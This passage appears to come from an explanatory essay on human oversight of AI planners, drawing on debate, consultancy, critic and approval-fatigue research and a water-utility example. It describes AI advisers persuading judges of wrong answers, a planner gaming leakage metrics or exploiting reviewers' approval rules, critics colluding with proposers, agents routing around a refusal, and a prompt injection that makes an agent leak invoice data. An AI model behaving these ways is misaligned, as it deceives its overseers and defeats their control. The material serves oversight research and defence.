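Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge did not get the decisive passage from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent would have quoted it. The head of operations would likewise have to think to ask about the dialysis clinic. With GPT-4, adding an opponent did not make judges more accurate, partly because GPT-4 was a poor liar. Judges were correct 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

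Later models argue better, which strengthens the case for adding a critic. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues varied how many drafts each adviser could choose from. With more drafts, consultants, who argue unopposed, became more persuasive and judges became less accurate. In debates, more persuasive advisers made judges more accurate, because the debater with the right answer gained more than the one with the wrong answer. Picking the most persuasive draft is selection for approval, applied to explanations instead of plans. A head of operations who hears only the proposer should therefore expect their review to get worse as the proposer becomes more persuasive.

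These results depend on the genuine extracts. Khan and colleagues expected that without them a dishonest debater could invent a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images as well as stories, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit in the story experiments therefore came from a second adviser providing evidence that the judge could not otherwise see.

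### Reviewers who already have an opinion

People have no strong feelings about a story they have not read, but the head of operations has views on leakage and perhaps on the planner. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied a subject on which people had already made up their minds. They asked 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o acted as consultant or as both debaters, for three rounds. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

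The average for consultancy hides large movements in both directions.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant defended | Judge correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 89.6% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 74.7% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 18.9% |

Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded half of the judges who had started with the right one to change their minds. People with mainstream views, who were more often right to begin with, were affected most, moving from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For sceptics, the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy was small enough to be chance. Consultancy also made people worse at judging how much they knew. The average squared error of their stated confidence was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, compared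 with 0.25 for answering "50%" every time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar comparison with a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants in the debate group chose between two statements, read a single debate, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

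The gain is statistically significant, but the debate group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so people who guessed again would also have improved. The group's final accuracy was still only 57.6%. Confidence gave some indication of who was right. Among all participants who judged a debate on the same question they first answered, 61% were correct, compared with 74% of those who gave a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

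### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

One objection to these experiments is that consultancy was bound to lose, because an adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time will mislead people. In those cases people hear only the wrong side, which is worse than hearing both. Real AI systems mostly defend the answer they rate as correct, so Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed *open consultancy*, in which the adviser picks the answer it will defend.

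Michael and colleagues had already answered this objection by explaining that they meant consultancy as a worst case, representing a system whose training rewarded answers that sound true to people who cannot check them. Another answer is that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a reviewer is protected. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes everything a mostly truthful AI system asserts. This judge would score better than most careful ones but would catch none of the system's false claims.

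They propose measuring how much an adviser gains by telling the truth:

log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an adviser has argued for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, so an adviser does slightly better by being honest. This measure does not depend on how often advisers lie. In a small test with 100 school mathematics problems and a weak AI judge, using squared errors instead of logarithms, debate scored about 1.4 and a single one-sided argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the adviser, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Questioning seems to have given the adviser more room to mislead, although the instructions also differed, because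 only the consultant was explicitly allowed to use incorrect arguments.

Debate shows less of an advantage when it is compared with open consultancy. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and let them question a language model that was right 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This half answered 73% of the questions correctly and the rest answered 69% correctly, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. On the questions that the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments did clearly better than those who had not. This result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs repeating, but it agrees with what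 Kenton and colleagues found for AI judges.

The utility cares most about those cases. Opposing arguments would be worth having even if they changed nothing for nine sound plans and exposed a flaw only in the tenth, though they would barely change measured accuracy.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the study closest to plan review. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In one of the two conditions, a critic then read the solution and either agreed or disagreed with it. Neither model had to defend a position it assessed as false. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The score below gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. The last columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the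 judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising what the other models had written.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
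| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. Judges then accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions, which corresponds to fewer false approvals by human reviewers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked less often once it had the critic's response. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not match the critic's benefit on the programming problems, so extra computing time alone does not explain that benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the same failure could easily occur in an office. A head of operations who receives a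 critic's report might assume that someone has checked the plan, and read both documents less carefully than they would have read the plan alone.

AI judges are not a safe substitute for the head of operations. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79% and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be chance, but Gemma-3-4B's is too large for that. These models already knew most of the answers, so good arguments for the wrong side could mislead them on more questions than good arguments for the right side could correct.

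### What further rounds added

When two advisers disagree, most of the evidence favours keeping their exchange short. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the critic's opening statement. In the pairings where the critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between two turns and four. Khan and colleagues let some human judges comment and ask questions after each round, and these judges were exactly as accurate as those who only read the transcript, although one would expect questions to steer the debaters towards the judge's doubts.

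With a single adviser, longer conversations seem to go with less accurate answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did much better than either the people or the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond one turn of conversation were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants succeeded by answering what they knew and copying the assistant on the rest, which requires no skill at catching mistakes. People may also have talked longer about questions they found hard, so the extra turns may not have caused the lower accuracy.

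One result suggests that further rounds can help. In a third of the wrongly judged debates that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, before either debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. The results probably differ because Elasky's judges had the whole problem in front of them and could test an objection directly, while Michael's had to wait for someone to quote the story. So if an engineer can settle the critic's objection to step 9 by redoing a sum, one written critique is enough. If the objection depends on simulation runs that only the advisers have seen, the proposer should get one reply and the critic one answer to it.

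### Critics that share the proposer's faults, or its aims

The easiest critic to add is a second copy of the planner, but it is likely to have the same gaps. Suppose a critic finds 80% of ordinary faults, but half of the plan's faults come from assumptions it shares with the proposer. If it misses all of those, it finds only 40% of the plan's faults. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of GPT-4's answers online. Half of them also received a list of checks that GPT-4 had suggested for its own answer. The suggestions did not help. In this group, 73% of final answers were correct, compared with 74% in the other group. Experts had judged that for every wrong answer at least one suggestion pointed in a useful direction, but often most of them did not. After their research, both groups were also more confident in GPT-4's answers,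 including the wrong ones.

Panels of AI judges show the same weakness. Carro and colleagues gave some judges a false belief before a debate and then let panels of seven discuss it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, correct minorities gave up their answer 11.1% of the time and mistaken minorities corrected theirs 27.8% of the time. Larger panels of one model were no more accurate than small ones.

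A critic could also cooperate with the proposer. Debate should discourage this because each side wins only if the other loses, but as with competing forecasters, the incentive works only on systems that care about the score. Two planners that both prefer remote control of the valves have a common interest in leaving step 4 unchallenged, and a reviewer could not tell the critic's silence from honest agreement. Critics can also miss errors without any such interest. In Elasky's experiments, they erred mainly by approving wrong solutions, so a critic's failure to find a problem is weaker evidence that a plan is good than it may seem.

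The utility can test a critic by planting faults in old plans and counting how many it reports. The test should also include some sound plans, because AI critics sometimes invent problems. A critic that misses the planted faults is no use, whatever the reason, but one that finds them all may only have recognised the test. Using a critic from a different developer than the planner's makes the two models less likely to miss the same faults or to cooperate, though many developers train on much the same text.

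### Arguments too long to expose

A critic may know that a forecast is wrong and still be unable to show where. Suppose the forecast for step 5 comes from a simulation with thousands of assumptions about pipes, valves and household habits. The critic points out that last winter's pressure readings do not fit the result. When the proposer asks which assumption is wrong, the critic names a few possibilities, and the proposer defends each of them well. A head of operations who judges by who won more of these arguments would side with the proposer, although the readings still do not fit. This can happen even when the proposer is honest, because it may not know where the error is either.

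Researchers call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*, and theorists have designed more elaborate forms of debate to reduce it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may end in a stalemate because the best arguments on both sides are too complex for the judge, but they hope the judge will at least remain unsure. Plan review has the advantage that nobody has to pick a winner. The head of operations can treat a stalemate as a refusal and ask for a version of step 5 whose forecast is based on a trial street. If they defer to the expert planner instead, long arguments become a way to get plans approved.

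Better debaters will not remove the difficulty if proposers also improve. Elasky and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others that tested oversight in four games. Debate was the most successful method for a given gap in skill, but every method failed more often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### How clever the critic has to be

Christiano has argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose the proposer drafts fifty explanations of step 9, predicts how the head of operations will react to each, and sends the one most likely to win approval. A critic of equal ability can read that explanation, make the same prediction, and warn the head of operations, ideally by explaining the mistake they are about to make. If the critic has all the information the proposer has, it can also allow for the explanation's effect when it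 estimates what the head of operations would conclude after careful thought. The proposer then cannot predictably push the critic's estimate in any direction.

The argument is persuasive if the critic really is the proposer's equal, but that is hard to arrange because the proposer has seen all fifty drafts and the critic has seen only one. Any single explanation may be a natural thing to write, so the critic cannot tell whether it was the only draft or the most flattering of many. Christiano answers that, after several messages, the errors will favour approval more often than chance would explain. Repeated review therefore helps the defence, provided that the same critic sees every round and the damage from the early rounds can be undone. The critic could detect the pattern sooner if the utility had its software keep the discarded drafts and show them to the critic.

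An objector raised with Christiano the case of conversations about values, where neither a person nor their AI assistant can say which reasoning is sound. One such question is how many top-floor flats may lose water pressure for an hour so that the district saves a million litres. A critic can point out a false figure in the proposer's case, but a slanted argument about fairness may contain no error. Christiano accepted that such attacks can work when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the reader and their assistant do not. In this example, the residents of those flats have that knowledge, and the utility can ask them.

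Requiring the critic to be as capable as the proposer also conflicts with requiring it to be independent. The system most certain to match the proposer is another copy of it, which will share its gaps. For the leakage plan, the best available compromise is probably a strong model from another developer together with an engineer who knows the hill district, since the engineer can notice a missing clinic without matching the planner's reasoning.

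### What the critic should attack

The critic should receive the plan, the forecasts, the utility's list of requirements and the original records, but not the proposer's conversation with the head of operations, which might persuade the critic too. A system that writes refutations of its own statements, as Kosoy proposed for annotated questions, cannot be isolated from its own arguments in this way.

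For each step, the critic should look for ways the step could be recorded as a success without working in practice. It would find step 9 this way, and also step 7, whose new meter position hides a leak. For each forecast, it should name the most important assumption and a measurement that could prove the forecast wrong within days. If several forecasts depend on the same map of the pipes, it should report them as one source of evidence.

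Omissions need the most attention, because a proposer never has to defend what it did not mention. The critic cannot find them from the plan alone, so it needs material that the proposer did not choose, such as old complaints, the road authority's calendar, and the register of customers with medical needs, where it would find the clinic within minutes.

The critic should attach the supporting record to every objection, and an engineer should open that record before the head of operations reads the proposer's reply. Otherwise the head of operations has to take the objection on trust, and the review may fail in the same way as Elasky's two failed pairings.

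### When a fresh person should take over

Carro and colleagues also combined the separate votes of human judges who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident judges. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest that human judges reached in the study. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A second reviewer is therefore most useful when they make their judgment before talking to the first.

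None of these experiments replaced a reviewer partway through, so the best time to do it has to be inferred from why it helps. The proposer has not learned what a new reviewer overlooks and has had no chance to persuade them. The utility should bring in a new reviewer for the final decision on any plan that has been revised several times. It should do so sooner if the head of operations drops an objection without seeing a new record or measurement, or has suggested so many changes that the plan is partly their own. The head of operations may still be right about the plan, but their approval is no longer strong evidence that it is good.

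A replacement reviewer lacks the first reviewer's knowledge. The head of operations has learned where the planner goes wrong, and perhaps knows about the clinic. The handover should therefore include the facts that came to light, the critic's open objections and the records for both, but leave out the proposer's explanations and the first reviewer's verdict.

The utility also has to decide what happens if the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each would approve 5% of unsound plans and 95% of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one approval is enough, nearly 10% of unsound plans pass, and a manager in a hurry can keep looking for a reviewer who agrees. If both must approve, only 0.25% of unsound plans pass, along with about 90% of sound ones. The 0.25% figure will be higher if the two share blind spots, so the second reviewer should come from another department, such as the customer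 service team, which takes calls about water outages.

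## Approving in stages: tired reviewers and steps that add up badly

The utility also has to decide when its reviewers give approval. They can approve all twelve steps at once, or approve each one when the planner is ready to carry it out. Approving them all at once lets reviewers compare the finished network with the present one, but they must rely on untested forecasts. If they approve step by step, they can check that each step worked before allowing the next. But they then judge each step against the network as the earlier steps left it, and they have to concentrate twelve times instead of once. If the planner needs permission for every valve it turns, they may have to give hundreds of approvals.

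### Improvements that make everything worse

Suppose the head of operations scores the network from 0 to 10 on cost, repair speed and safety, where higher is better. They approve any change that improves two of the three scores, and the planner proposes three changes in a row.

| State of the network | Cost | Speed | Safety | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| After the first change | 6 | 6 | 1 | Cost and speed |
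| After the second change | 7 | 2 | 2 | Cost and safety |
| After the third change | 3 | 3 | 3 | Speed and safety |

Every change passes, yet the network ends up worse on cost, speed and safety. The rule fails because it counts improvements without measuring their size. The first change gives up four points of safety to gain one point each for cost and speed. A head of operations who added up the scores instead would get totals of 15, 13, 11 and 9, and would refuse the first change. Giving more weight to cost could let one or two of the changes through, but no fixed set of positive weights would let through all three, because the final weighted total would always be lower than the first.

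The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that someone who controls the agenda can usually lead a majority from any outcome to any other through a series of votes. In his model, each voter has an ideal outcome in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending on roads and spending on schools, and votes for whichever of two options is closer to it. The result holds unless the voters' ideal outcomes have a rare kind of symmetry. Every voter can end up with an outcome they like less than the one they started with. The agenda setter has to know what the voters want, and the voters must judge each pair of options without looking ahead.

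Cost, speed and safety work like three voters in the table. The mechanism is the same as McKelvey's, though the match is not exact, because his voters each have an ideal point and nobody thinks a network can be too safe. The mechanism doesn't work on a single person with a stable overall ranking, because someone who prefers each new state to the one before also prefers the last state to the first.

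Real reviewers may not have such a ranking. If the finance, operations and safety managers vote on each step and two signatures are enough, the utility is holding the kind of majority vote that McKelvey described. A lone reviewer can behave the same way if they use a checklist, or if they care most about cost when the budget is due and most about safety after a main bursts. A planner that can predict these shifts could time its requests to suit them.

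### Offers that the reviewer can only accept or refuse

Even a perfectly consistent reviewer is at a disadvantage if the planner makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this in 1978 with an official who proposes a budget and voters who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending falls back to a fixed level. The voters accept any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so the official picks a favourite from the budgets that would pass.

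Suppose the head of operations thinks the planner should control 20 valves remotely, and considers an excess as bad as an equal shortfall. The planner controls 8 now. If it favors controlling more valves and proposes 31, the head of operations will accept, because 11 too many is slightly better than 12 too few. They understand the offer, so this is not a false approval, but they would have chosen 20 themselves.

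The planner can ask for more when the fallback is worse. If refusing would leave the utility with only 2 working remote valves, the head of operations would accept 37. Approval in stages adds to the danger because an early step can worsen the fallback for a later one. If an early step disbands the crew that turns valves by hand, refusing remote control later would leave the utility much worse off. The head of operations should therefore be able to change the proposed number of remote valves instead of only accepting or refusing it, and should keep the crew until the new system has been shown to work.

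### Risks that nobody adds up

A reviewer may also find every step acceptable and never consider the total risk. If each step has an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one does is 11% for twelve steps and 26% for thirty, by the same calculation as for repeated submissions. A head of operations might approve thirty steps that together carry a 26% chance of cutting off the hill district, but would never accept that risk in a single step. To keep the total below 5% over thirty steps, the average risk per step would have to stay below about 0.17%. As with false approvals, the utility could set a limit on total risk at the start and subtract the estimated risk of each step it approves.

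Adding up the risks of separate steps is not enough if the steps affect each other. Lowering the night-time pressure or sealing off an old main may, on its own, leave the dialysis clinic with enough water. If the utility does both, the clinic may depend on one remaining main with too little pressure. A request to approve the second step may not mention the first.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from office work. A user asks an AI agent to check supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the full invoice records into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't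 know how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
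| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two screens showed the same facts, but the final one combined them into a statement such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows". With that screen, people approved fewer forbidden requests and decided faster, though the difference in approvals could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen.

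Reviewers have to learn the combined effect from a source other than the agent. Hossain and colleagues used a separate program that recorded what the agent did and traced which files it had made from which. In a test without human reviewers, this program detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent did something forbidden fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The utility could do something similar by rerunning its own hydraulic model before each approval, with all the steps so far included.

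### Money already spent and approvals already given

By the eighth step, the utility has spent part of its budget and the head of operations has probably defended the plan to the board. Money that can't be recovered should not affect the decision to continue, but it often does. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an airline that could spend $1 million on a plane inferior to a competitor's. When the money would complete a project that was already 90% finished, 85% chose to spend it, compared with 17% when the scenario mentioned no earlier spending.

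Choices with real consequences have shown weaker effects. Arkes and Blumer also arranged for some buyers of theatre season tickets to get an unexpected discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about four plays and those with discounts went to about three, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second half. The Many Labs project (2014) repeated another hypothetical test, asking more than 6,000 people whether they would go to a football game in freezing weather. People were about 0.3 standard deviations more willing to go if they imagined having paid for the ticket than if they imagined getting it free, a modest effect.

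Other studies found that money already spent had little or no effect. Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro (2010) sold a water disinfectant to households in Zambia and gave some of them surprise discounts. Households that paid more were no more likely to use it. Daniel Friedman and colleagues (2007) had people search for treasure in a computer game and found only small and inconsistent effects.

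In research on commitment, too, later studies found weaker effects than early ones. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser (1966) found that 76% of householders agreed to put up a large road-safety sign after agreeing to a small one on the same subject, compared with 17% of those who had received no earlier request. A 1983 review by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found a much smaller average effect, and nearly half of the experiments showed no effect or the opposite one. Barry Staw (1976) found that business students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues (1993) found little sign of this pattern in seven comparisons with 365 people.

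The head of operations should therefore expect to be somewhat inclined to continue, but much less than the best-known experiments suggest. Continuing can also be the right choice. If a good repair is nine-tenths complete, the last tenth may be well worth its cost. At each checkpoint, the head of operations could write down what the remaining work would cost and achieve, and ask whether they would start it today on those terms. Someone who approved none of the earlier steps is better placed to answer.

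### How often people approve

Programming agents provide the best data on approval fatigue because they constantly ask for permission. The AI company Anthropic makes one called Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected whole plans much more often, 39% of the time.

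Careful reviewers could also produce these figures. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them. A plan gives a user more to dislike than a single command does, and a user who rejects one may just want something different. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

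Anthropic published this experiment to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not have damaged anything of their own, so a head of operations has more reason to be careful than they did. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is a reason not to ask the same person for fifty approvals in a row.

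Other studies support this, though their rates differ widely. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of the requests they saw for actions that went beyond the task, depending on how the permissions worked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to finish, and warns against treating it as a sign of trust.

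People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The technology news site The Decoder reported that, in an earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code, new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may be moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That can work for lowering the pressure, which the utility can reverse within hours, but it doesn't protect the utility if the first sign of trouble comes after a crew has sealed the wrong main.

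### Whether overseeing wears people down

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in ways that can go deeper. When an agent does the work that used to keep people skilled and leaves them the duller task of approving it, they lose practice, know less about what is happening and trust fluent explanations more. They are then poorly prepared to notice when something rare and serious goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

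Mitchell and colleagues draw on several kinds of evidence. Research on automation links long use to weaker skills and lower vigilance. In studies of chatbots, users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced programmers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and some report that supervising agents is so dull that they struggle to stay involved. In one early study, people writing essays with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions.

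This makes the argument plausible but doesn't prove it. Writing an essay with an AI system differs from reviewing its plans, and many of the other studies measured people who used automation for their own work. Self-reports cannot show how many faults someone now misses. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is more relevant, but it happened within single sessions, so it shows tiredness or habit rather than a lasting loss of skill. A convincing test would follow the same reviewers for months, plant faults in the plans they see, and compare these reviewers with colleagues who kept doing the work by hand.

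One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for someone to judge, while someone using an agent has to authorise a series of actions as the agent carries them out. That may be harder, but people may still be able to learn it. The precautions are easy enough to take before we know whether they can. The utility's engineers could plan one district's repairs each year without the AI system, take breaks between reviews, and rotate between reviewing and other work.

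### Where to put the checkpoints

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often force users to choose between constant requests and giving up control. Users could instead write rules in advance, but they may make them too loose. Among the first 94 participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. The remaining option is to ask less often, at points where the answer matters more.

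Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where checks save the most time. When a user finds a mistake, they look back through every step since the last check, correct the first wrong one and wait for the agent to redo the rest. Checks that are far apart make this search longer, and checks that are close together waste time when nothing is wrong. If the agent carries out step k correctly with probability pₖ, the chance that everything is still correct at step j, after a check at step i, is

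pᵢ₊₁ × pᵢ₊₂ × … × pⱼ

The method uses these probabilities to find the expected time for every possible gap between checks, working backwards from the last step. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. A user who has just checked the first step should check again after the second and the third, then let the last two run without a check between them. In an experiment with 48 people, checks placed by this method reduced the time to finish a task by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

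The method minimises the user's time but assumes that people recognise a wrong result and that the agent can redo any step. Step 9 could pass every such check, because reported leakage falls exactly as the planner predicted. If nobody can undo a step, reviewers have to check it beforehand, when they need to give a binding answer anyway. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists irreversible actions among the triggers for human approval, along with high-stakes decisions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stating in the request whether the user could reverse the action.

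For the leakage plan, the head of operations could approve the whole plan in principle and then stop the work at four points:

- before the planner gains remote control of any valves
- after the trial of lower pressure on one street
- before anyone moves a meter or changes how the utility calculates leakage
- before a crew seals the old main

Installing listening devices and repairing known leaks could go ahead between these stops.

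### Who decides when to stop

The utility could let the planner decide when to ask for permission. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) modelled an agent that chooses whether to act or ask, and a human who chooses whether to trust it or examine the action. They proved that if the two have suitably linked incentives and asking is a burden to the agent, any extra independence that benefits the agent cannot make the human worse off. The designer has to create those incentives. A planner that values control of the valves for its own sake would not meet the conditions, and in this model the human cannot stop an agent that chooses not to ask. Overman and Bayati tested the idea with language models in both roles, so the result doesn't show how well a human would perform. The utility should set its four stops itself and let the planner add more.

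A separate AI system could watch for problems between approvals. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether a model that is good at explaining failures is also good at preventing them. An agent handled refunds, cancellations and stock for a simulated online shop. In one test, a second model saw a complete failed run and could replace one action. In another, it watched the run as it happened and could replace one action just before an irreversible step. The researchers then replayed the run to measure how much the replacement raised the agent's chance of success.

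GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points when it looked back at failed runs, but by only 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read another document, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterward. Three other models showed no clear gap between reviewing failed runs and supervising live. A small open-weight model was one of the two best live supervisors, although the difference between those two could be chance. The utility should therefore test supervisors on live decisions before choosing one, since how well a supervisor analyzes last year's failures may not predict how well it supervises live. The agents in these tests made honest mistakes, so the results don't show how a supervisor would cope with an agent that was trying to mislead it.

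For routine commands, an automatic check may be better than a tired person. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. It does not read the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decisions. In an earlier test, however, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. A planner's supervisor could make the same mistake by treating approval of one pressure reduction as approval of the next. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

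### What to compare at each stop

At every stop, the head of operations should compare the proposed state with both the current network and the original one. In the cycle example, this would have blocked the second change, because (7, 2, 2) is worse than (5, 5, 5) on two of the three scores. It would not have blocked the first, which improved cost and speed while safety fell from 5 to 1. The utility therefore also needs a minimum for each score that applies however much the other scores improve.

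It also needs limits on totals. A rule that no step may lower the pressure by more than 5% allows a fall of 23% over five steps. A limit on the total reduction at each connection since the start would prevent this. The utility could set similar limits on the number of valves under remote control and on the total risk. Its own staff should keep the running totals, because a planner that keeps them could reset the baseline after each approval.

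A refusal also has to cover more than the exact request. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route when a user denies them permission. This helps if the user objected to the method, but not if they objected to the aim. If the head of operations refuses step 9 without saying why, the planner may propose a new formula for leakage that has the same effect. The head of operations should record that no step may lower reported leakage without reducing the water that escapes, and check later requests against that rule.

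### Planted faults

None of these stops helps if reviewers no longer read what they approve. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing this by occasionally showing reviewers a proposal with a serious error and blocking it before it can take effect. It also proposes recording how long reviewers take, how often they change proposals and how often they refuse them. If approval has become a formality, the system has more independence than its rules allow.

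Catching a few planted faults proves little about a reviewer, because one who catches only 90% of them still has a 35% chance of catching ten in a row. To be 95% confident that a reviewer catches at least 90%, the utility would need to see them catch 29 in a row. One leakage plan with four stops doesn't have room for that many tests, so the utility would have to spread them over many plans or have the reviewer work through old plans between projects.

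The faults used to test reviewers should resemble the ones that matter. A reviewer who spots an order to shut off the whole district may still approve a revised estimate of household use, or a pressure change that overlooks the clinic. As with held-back checks, the planner should not see the tests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed fault with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that employers could use such monitoring to rate staff. A reviewer who expects punishment for every miss may refuse sound steps to be safe, so the test needs some sound proposals too, as a test of a critic does.

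## Using approvals as training feedback

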